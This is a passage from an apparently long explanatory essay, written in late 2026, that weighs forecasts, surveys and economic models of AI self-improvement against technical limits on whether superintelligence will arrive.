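But listing more routes can also raise the estimate. If ten routes each have a 10 percent chance and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. Assuming independence is just as misleading here if the routes share an obstacle, such as a shortage of chips. The result depends on whether the list of routes is complete and whether the probabilities account for what the stages and routes have in common.

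### When a detailed story seems too likely

Detailed scenarios attract the opposite criticism, that they make an outcome seem more probable than it is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States was to break off relations with the Soviet Union the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would break off relations with the Soviet Union. The second group gave a higher probability on average, although two events together can't be more likely than one alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the story more convincing.

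The same could happen to readers of *AI 2027*, which was presented as one of many possible futures. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *50* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vague claims are more likely to be true, but thought it valuable to work through specific hypotheses even if each is unlikely. A reader who rejects a detail of the scenario may therefore have little reason to reject its general direction.

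Scenarios can also get dates wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs one period at a time. A commenter in the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* pointed out that repeatedly choosing the most likely next step gives dates that are systematically too early, because delays can be long but there is a limit to how early anything can happen. Suppose progress requires four steps, each with a 60 percent chance of taking one year and a 40 percent chance of taking three. A scenario that picks the more likely duration for each step ends after four years. But the chance that every step takes one year is only 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, and the median total is eight years.

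One of the scenario's authors replied that they had chosen 2027 directly as the most likely year for AGI, rather than by adding up likely steps. That answers the criticism of their method, but readers could still mistake the most likely year for the year by which AGI was more likely than not. The authors added a note in November 2025 to prevent this misunderstanding.

On most measures, AI progress has so far been slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted, but not by much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated progress on its quantitative predictions at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later at about 75 percent. But the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November is five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but their predictions were specific enough to check.

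Less dramatic forecasts did worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, had expected even less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. This is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it sounds extreme. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, since a forecaster can be right about the next 18 months of test scores and wrong about whether AI will keep improving far beyond the level of human experts.

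### What forecasters expected in November 2026

Several people published new forecasts after METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained his in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He then hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, which he summarized in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave his view in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) and reported the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's view in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

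| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | None stated with the forecast |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion leading to AI more competent than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 | His group's forecasts assume no substantial slowdown |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 | None stated with the forecast |
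| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | None stated with the forecast |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 | Later if companies or governments slow development |
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | No slowing down |

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI had learned so quickly to solve well-defined problems in mathematics. Ord had objected that mathematics is more than proof, and that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of inquiry. Patel answers that AI research depends on these abilities much less than mathematics does, because companies mainly want methods that work and can test them by experiment. This is a reason to expect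 AI to become very good at AI research. His forecast for every other field also depends on the premise that automating AI research will compress a great deal of progress into about a year.

That premise is also the main point on which Erdil and Kokotajlo differ. Erdil doubts that AI could keep accelerating its own progress over many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of computing power and little new data. He put the chance of this at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. His median date for full automation, 2040, is consistent with that estimate because AI could still automate all work later or by a slower route. That median also means he sees about an even chance that full automation will not have happened by then.

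Most of these events fall short of superintelligence as defined here. An AI that matches the best expert in every field is not yet far more capable than humans, though many fast copies of it might be. Mowshowitz counts even the superhuman AI researcher as superintelligence, although it might surpass humans only at AI research. Treating forecasts of these events as predictions of superintelligence assumes that the events will lead to it, without estimating how likely that is.

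A forecast's conditions matter just as much. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 if nobody slows development down, and a 10 percent chance if somebody does. If they also put the chance of a slowdown at 30 percent, their overall probability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38 percent. Quoting the 50 percent without its condition assumes that no slowdown will happen.

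### What the surveys ask researchers to assume

The large surveys of AI researchers include a similar condition. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the survey asked about the full automation of all occupations, the 50 percent date was 2116. The two questions sound similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording. The answers also predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

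The assumption is sensible for a survey about technology, because AI researchers have no special knowledge of the chances of nuclear war. But it excludes many of Chalmers's defeaters, so a respondent who expects a war to end research this century could still give an early date. It also isn't clear whether a deliberate halt counts as a "negative disruption", so respondents may have differed on whether to include that possibility in their estimates.

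The survey therefore can't show that superintelligence is only a matter of time. If disruption has a 20 percent chance of preventing such machines before 2047, and the survey's 50 percent estimate holds in the remaining cases, the overall probability by that year is 40 percent. The event in the survey is also, again, only a step toward superintelligence.

An older survey did ask about the next step. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned several groups of experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They used the same assumption about scientific activity when asking for the date of human-level machine intelligence. They then asked respondents to suppose such machines existed and estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within the following thirty years. The median answer was 75 percent, which leaves a 25 percent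 chance that superintelligence would take more than thirty years to follow human-level AI, or would never come.

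## Whether the measured feedback is strong enough

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how much further progress each improvement in AI makes possible, which researchers can try to measure. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback could produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power for training do not grow.

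Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that becomes infinite at a finite date, while other researchers use "software intelligence explosion" for any self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware.

### The links in the loop

In the basic loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities exceeds 1:

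return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is how much more efficient algorithms become, in the long run, when research effort rises by 1 percent. The other two elasticities measure how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. Because the condition multiplies the three, a very low value for one can make the feedback too weak even if the other two are high.

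A shortage of human labor would weaken the link from capability to research effort. If AI can write code but can't judge which problems matter, extra AI labor has to wait for people to make that judgment. Computing power can run short at several points, because companies need it to run the AI researchers, test their ideas and train the next model. A lack of good data would weaken the link from algorithms to capability, since even a better learning method needs good data to learn from.

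### Estimating returns from past progress

In Jones's equation, the return to research is λ/β, and researchers can estimate it without knowing λ or β separately. The growth rate of efficiency is proportional to R^λ / A^β, where R is research effort and A is efficiency. If that growth rate has been steady, R^λ and A^β must have grown at the same pace, which gives:

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

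Suppose efficiency doubled every 12 months while research effort doubled every 18 months. The return is 1.5, because each doubling of effort came with one and a half doublings of efficiency. If AI then did all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency would double the AI workforce, which would produce another one and a half doublings, and progress would accelerate. With a return below 1, each doubling of the workforce would produce less than one further doubling of efficiency.

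In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) applied this method to several fields. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a leading system at a fixed level of performance fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They compared these rates with growth in the number of researchers and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown.

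Other estimates vary. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives Eth and Davidson's range as 1 to 4 and lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant field, but computing power was also growing during the periods behind all these figures. If researchers needed the extra chips to find better algorithms, the method overstates the researchers' contribution.

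### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Eth and Davidson treat the limited computing power available for experiments as a major obstacle. With a fixed number of chips, a million AI researchers would have the same capacity for experiments as a thousand human researchers. But they point out that algorithmic progress has also reduced the computing power experiments need, so the same chips could run more of them over time.

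*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how seriously limited computing power would hold back AI research. Its model combines research labor and computing power into a single quantity, research effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough research labor can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of computing power caps research effort however much labor is added.

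Suppose labor and computing power have equal weight, and labor increases a thousandfold while computing power stays the same. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 2, research effort rises about 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double.

If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to be greater than β, as before. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

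They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all research computing power as the input, σ was 2.58, which means labor could readily substitute for computing power. But σ fell to −0.10 when they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor adds nothing without extra experiments.

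Both results come from the same 27 observations. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as if they were using it to replace labor. But models also grew so quickly that the price of one large experiment rose faster than wages. Since companies spent more of their budgets on experiments even as experiments became more expensive, they seem unable to do without them.

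Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right. The one based on raw computing power uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the models should not have changed the result. They also lacked figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. An error in that ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed over time, it could badly distort the estimate for large experiments. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the ratio is poorly known. It holds that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs.

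A related worry is that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the available training runs limit how far better algorithms can raise capability. They show that capability then stagnates on fixed hardware, however good the algorithms become.

### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Jones's equation also treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research: no number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, all of them needed, and separates two ways in which AI can improve:

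- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is how much research output AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

With a fixed number of people and chips, a software intelligence explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. With Tadepalli's baseline numbers, even unlimited AI labor could raise research output only about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, or about 370-fold if it could do 90 percent. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks.

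Each condition has its own return, which must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates these returns from six inputs. The growth rates are yearly and logarithmic, so a rate of 0.92 means multiplying by about 2.5 each year.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI efficiency on fixed tasks | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth in research labor | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth in the length of tasks AI can do | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
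| Share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| How steeply the amount of work falls off as tasks get longer | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| How easily one task can substitute for another (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The efficiency return is the efficiency figure, 0.92, divided by the labor figure, 0.86, which gives 1.07. Half the weight in the efficiency figure comes from the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. The rest comes from three longer-term studies of training efficiency. The labor figure comes from staff numbers at leading AI companies since late 2022.

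Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability from METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which an explosion on fixed hardware couldn't use, so only the 46 percent due to software counts. The next step is to work out how much human work each doubling removes. With a value of 1.31 for how steeply work falls off with task length, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The capability return is then:

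(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The last digit depends on rounding in the inputs. The factor 1 − 0.61 is there because the remaining human tasks hold research back less when other tasks can partly substitute for them.

Both baseline estimates exceed 1, but the 95 percent intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. A reduction of about 6 percent would take the efficiency return below 1, and estimates of efficiency growth vary by far more than that, from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that help models of every size, which matters if the worry about training runs is right. Adding computing power for experiments to the research inputs would also raise their growth from 0.86 to about 1.15 and lower the efficiency return to 0.8.

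The capability return has a larger margin, but it depends on how much work lies in long tasks. Tadepalli estimated this from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours. Including tasks of one hour or more lowers the estimate from 1.31 to 0.52, which means AI takes over only 30 percent of the remaining human work with each doubling of its time horizon. If tasks also can't substitute for one another at all, the return falls to about 0.54 with the other inputs unchanged.

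To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Either condition can fail, but they rarely fail together. The median capability return in these draws is 2.01, well below 3.45, because the ranges for the two least certain inputs extend further below their baselines than above them. The 49 percent figure is the share of outcomes above the threshold when inputs are drawn from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion.

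The calculation shows that the rate of efficiency progress is the most useful input to measure next. Knowing it alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

The model also leaves out experiments, so it can't be used to answer the question Whitfill and Wu raised. On the other hand, it may underestimate what fully automated research could do, because it assumes that humans always do some of the tasks and treats AI that surpasses the best human researchers as only more efficient.

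### How much research the current systems add

Cunningham and colleagues tried to check the loop against reported productivity gains. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled every year. They estimated the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, based on how computing power relates to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 percent.

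Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. The company's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. If they were right, and Claude had added almost nothing to their productivity at the start of the period, each point corresponded to a 9 percent increase in productivity, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated. Labor is also only one input to research, so total research effort would have risen less than productivity. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the feedback was probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but was getting stronger.

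An average over 16 points can hide such a change. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. So the calculation is better evidence about the past two years than about the most recent model.

Other sources also report speedups, but they measure different things. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. OpenAI increased the share of its research computing power that goes to AI coding a hundredfold in six months, which shows how much the company values the work but doesn't measure its results. The increase also means research effort may have grown faster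 than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If it did, and algorithmic progress didn't speed up as well, the return to research would be lower than 1.

Even a large, real speedup may not sustain itself. Suppose AI made all research ten times as fast and then stopped improving as a researcher. Each year would bring a decade of progress, which Ord considers dangerous enough, but along the same curve as before. Showing that the loop sustains itself requires knowing how much the speedup grows when AI improves.

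### AI that designs the experiments

The best direct test of AI as a researcher is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). It is designed to measure how well AI decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, separately from how well it writes code. The model being tested acts as the Researcher and describes each experiment in words. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. Human experts worked with the same coding model under the same limits of 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours in all.

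The test has eight tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved with 40, it has a compute multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

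This matters to the dispute over computing power because an AI that gets the same result from half the computing has, in effect, doubled the company's capacity for experiments of that kind. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, assuming that it would continue and that it applied to research at the leading companies. The model's probability that better experimental judgment alone could sustain an explosion rose from 51 to 88 percent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

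It is uncertain whether the trend applies there. All the experiments ran on one chip, one at a time, while those that Whitfill and Wu worry about can be nearly as large as training a leading model. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. And the acceleration appears only in how soon models reach a given score. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of speeding up. The tasks leave plenty of room above the best human result, so models seem to be reaching good solutions much sooner without finding correspondingly better ones.

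TasteVal also gives the Researcher its problem, and choosing one may be harder for AI. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what scientists in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the scientists' work but fell far behind in concrete approaches and expected success. This test rewards agreement with human scientists, so a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued would count against the model. Human judgment isn't a very reliable standard either. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and estimated that experienced researchers would agree with its answers about which proposal was better only 77 percent of the time.

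### Why measurements now can't settle what happens later

As Ord concluded, even exact measurements of today's feedback can't settle whether an explosion is coming unless researchers know the form of the equation. The reason is easiest to see with smooth growth. If capability A rises at a rate f(A), each small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). The time needed to reach infinite capability is the sum of all these times:

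∫ dA / f(A), from today's level to infinity

An explosion, in Ord's strict sense, is growth to infinity at a finite date. It occurs only if this total is finite and the rate stays above zero, so that growth never stops. Measurements cover a short stretch at the beginning, and the total depends on everything after it.

The following example uses the earlier equation dA/dt = kA^r, but lets the exponent r change once capability has risen tenfold. Capability starts at 1 and initially rises by 1 per year.

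| r up to 10 times the start | r after that | 10 times the start | 1,000,000 times the start | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 years | 4.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 years | 30.2 years | never |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 years | 10.1 years | 10.8 years |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.9 years | 74.2 years | never |

The exponent is the same in the top two rows over the first tenfold rise, so even a perfect measurement over that range could not show which one leads to an explosion. The third row looks unpromising at first but later explodes. Capability passes a million in all four rows because these equations put no ceiling on it, but the time this takes ranges from under five years to 74.

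Such measurements are still some evidence, but measurements of AI capability are rough, and near the threshold small differences lead to very different futures. An efficiency return of 1.07 with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52 is therefore close to the least informative result possible.

The choice of measure can also mislead. Tadepalli's capability estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which could in principle become infinite. This would mean only that AI could do the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. The AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn quickly from a few examples. Ord suggests also tracking how the returns change over time and asking companies to report how long each round of improvement takes. Those reports would show whether the rounds are getting shorter, but not how short they can become.

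## Technical limits that could stop the climb short of superintelligence

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that every real growth process eventually levels off, and that even strong feedback can't carry AI past a ceiling. A programmer might cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but can never make the page arrive before the user asks for it. Kaplan concludes that runaway self-improvement is impossible. But the browser in his example has already sped up a hundredfold, and it could still get much faster before reaching the limit.

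The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) discusses a real example, world population, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected a plateau of around 11 billion by 2100. Even so, a prediction in 1975 that the population would double again would have been correct.

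To refute the claim that superintelligence is only a matter of time, a technical limit must lie below the level of superintelligence, and developers must have no way around it.

The known laws of physics and computation don't clearly meet either condition. Genewein and colleagues list several limits that these laws impose, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. They also say that no superintelligence will play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching impossibly many positions. Yet chess programs passed the best human players long ago by using good approximations.

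The six technical bottlenecks in their report are more plausible ceilings: too little data, too few resources, an inadequate paradigm, harder research, a barrier to forming new concepts, and the difficulty of evaluating superhuman systems. They propose a counter to each and consider it an open question which will matter.

### Data, resources and the current method

AI models are growing faster than the supply of new text they can learn from. A model trained naively on its own output is likely to level off or even get worse. Genewein and colleagues suggest letting a model use extra computing power to improve its answers, then training the next model on the improved versions. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in a similar way. It used its current skill to guide a search for better moves, trained itself to favor the moves it found, and repeated this until it was superhuman.

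Simulations and interaction with the world can supply more data. If these sources grow along with computing power, the shortage of human text will slow progress but not stop it. But the rules of a game determine who has won, which gave AlphaZero an advantage that AI lacks in most fields.

Resources are a firmer limit, at least on how long today's pace can last. If spending on AI hardware kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would rise by a factor of more than 9,500 in ten years. Even if it started at $100 billion a year, it would reach about $950 trillion, roughly eight times the annual output of the world economy.

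So this growth has to slow, but other sources of progress could continue. If spending stayed constant while hardware and algorithms kept improving at the rates DeepMind estimates, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of about 11-fold, so each tenfold increase would take 18 months instead of 11.

However, these trends may depend on spending, since researchers use additional chips to find better algorithms. A shortage of resources could cause a long plateau if efficiency also stopped improving, but otherwise it would mainly delay superintelligence.

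The paradigm bottleneck is the possibility that large neural networks trained by current methods can't reach AGI. Genewein and colleagues report broad agreement that training ever larger models to predict text won't be enough. Developers have already added training by trial and error, external tools and extra computation when the model is used. These additions might not fix some problems, such as confident false statements and difficulty learning continually from experience. The proposed solution is a new paradigm, which AI systems short of AGI could help find, though nobody can say when. The limits of current methods wouldn't necessarily apply to it.

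### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

The growing difficulty of research is one of five reasons Thorstad gives for doubting the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human through a sustained period of accelerating growth. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow.

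He first argues that sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so he gives it a low initial probability and demands correspondingly strong evidence.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first, leaving the harder ones. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because it comes from the supply of ideas rather than from who does the research.

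The third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. The fourth is physical constraints. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reserve modeling.

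This last reason depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each equal gain in rating points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor. Those steady gains also took chess programs from below the human level to far above it. Slow returns stop AI short of superintelligence only if the necessary computing power runs out first.

In reply to the argument that research gets harder, Genewein and colleagues say that artificial researchers could be added much faster than human ones. They and Thorstad cite the same study of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Training human researchers takes years, but a company with spare chips could start 18 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours. Even with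 constant spending, the 4.5-fold yearly growth in effective compute would allow an 18-fold increase in about two years, rather than the 43 years it took in the chip industry.

The Moore's law figures also support acceleration better than Thorstad suggests. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, while research effort doubled only about every ten. The method described earlier for estimating returns to research gives a return of about 5, well above the threshold of 1. Ideas can therefore become harder to find without preventing acceleration. But transistor counts don't measure intelligence, and more artificial researchers wouldn't by themselves provide the factories and experiments that chip research needs.

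Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticizes the arguments for an explosion. He objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person covers only the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't show that design ability rises with intelligence.

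He also examines a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving AI. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for each unit of improvement. If optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence I and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. In Bostrom's model, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date because he also assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes the rate of improvement proportional to I².

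Bostrom supported that assumption by supposing that AI's capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad answers that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant and that doubling hardware doesn't double intelligence. Without those two suppositions, the historical record doesn't support falling recalcitrance.

The arguments so far concern rapid growth. Thorstad notes that intelligence rising by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, which is far too slow for an explosion. But growth at that rate would still lead to superintelligence, so it is consistent with the claim that superintelligence is only a matter of time. To refute that claim, Thorstad would have to show that his obstacles would stop growth before it reached superintelligence. He argues mainly that they would slow it,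 and he doesn't estimate where a ceiling might be.

### Mathematical limits on runaway growth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, derive conditions under which capability can't become infinite at a finite date. One of their theorems starts from this inequality:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) · φ(t)

- I is the AI's capability.
- φ(t) is the fastest rate at which the available power, memory and data connections allow the AI to process information. The scarcest of the three sets the rate.
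- Φ(I) is the factor by which the AI's current capability multiplies that rate.

The theorem requires two assumptions. The total of φ over any finite period must be finite, which a limited power supply guarantees. The integral of dI/Φ(I) from today's level to infinity must also be infinite, which is true if Φ grows no faster than in proportion to I. If Φ grows as I², the second assumption fails, and the theorem can't rule out a runaway even on a fixed power supply.

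When both assumptions hold, the theorem rules out infinite capability but not very high capability. For example, if Φ(I) = I and φ stays at 0.5 a year, capability can grow up to 148-fold in ten years and 22,000-fold in twenty.

Jafari and colleagues measure an AI's capability by how far its errors on a fixed set of tests have fallen toward the lowest possible level, on a logarithmic scale. If the errors start at eight times the minimum, capability can rise by only log 8, or about 2.1 units. Capability measured this way can never become infinite, however strong the feedback. But this limit comes from the tests, and an AI that reached it might still be improving at other tasks.

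### What an AI can learn from itself

Other formal results concern AI that learns only from its own output. A theorem called the data-processing inequality holds that processing data can't add information about its source. Editing a photograph, for example, can't recover a detail that the camera never recorded.

In their July survey, Chen, Wang and Qu describe Hector Zenil's result that a model degenerates if the share of outside information in its training signal shrinks toward zero. Zenil makes a narrower claim in the revised paper, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), and acknowledges that corrections from outside information can add up without limit over time even as its share shrinks toward zero.

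The paper also exempts neural networks that really do what it calls symbolic model synthesis, which means building and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models. AI agents that write programs, run them and learn from the results may already do this to some extent.

A system with limited information can still become more skilled by doing more computation with what it has. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but finding that move can take enormous computation. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by doing some of that computation, without new facts about the world. Mathematics is similar, because theorems follow from axioms. Limited information matters more in biology and history, where reasoning can't replace missing observations.

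Chen, Wang and Qu also report a computability theorem by Chien-Ping Lu. Under its assumptions, an AI that revises itself a finite number of times can't escape the limits of its current class of computation. But superintelligence doesn't need to escape those limits, as Chalmers replied to Bringsjord.

Tom Schaul is more optimistic. He argues that a closed system can master any skill if its feedback is informative and matches the real goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. These conditions are demanding. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be closed. Researchers haven't established how much outside information a system needs to avoid degrading.

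### The pre-Newtonian model

The abstraction barrier is a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report. People form concepts such as force by observing and acting on the world, and then write about them. An AI trained on that writing inherits the concepts without having to discover any. It might therefore become superhuman in speed and memory but remain unable to think beyond the ideas people already have.

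To illustrate this, Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern AI model on as much text as today's models receive, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. The model would have no calculus, no law of universal gravitation and no theory of electromagnetism. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

An AI trained only on text from Newton's time probably couldn't work out Einstein's physics, but no person of that time could have done it either. People took centuries to get from Newton to Einstein, and in that time they built telescopes, measured the speed of light and ran experiments that contradicted their theories. A fair comparison would give the AI instruments and time as well. The example is good evidence that old text isn't enough to produce new physics, but it doesn't show that an AI able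 to experiment would be stuck.

Genewein and colleagues also suggest that learning through interaction could overcome the barrier. They expect this to be slow in some fields, because an AI that can invent a hypothesis in seconds must still wait for a chemical reaction to finish or an organism to grow. Progress might then be only as fast as experimental science, which would delay superintelligence but not rule it out.

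### What the proofs of 2026 count against

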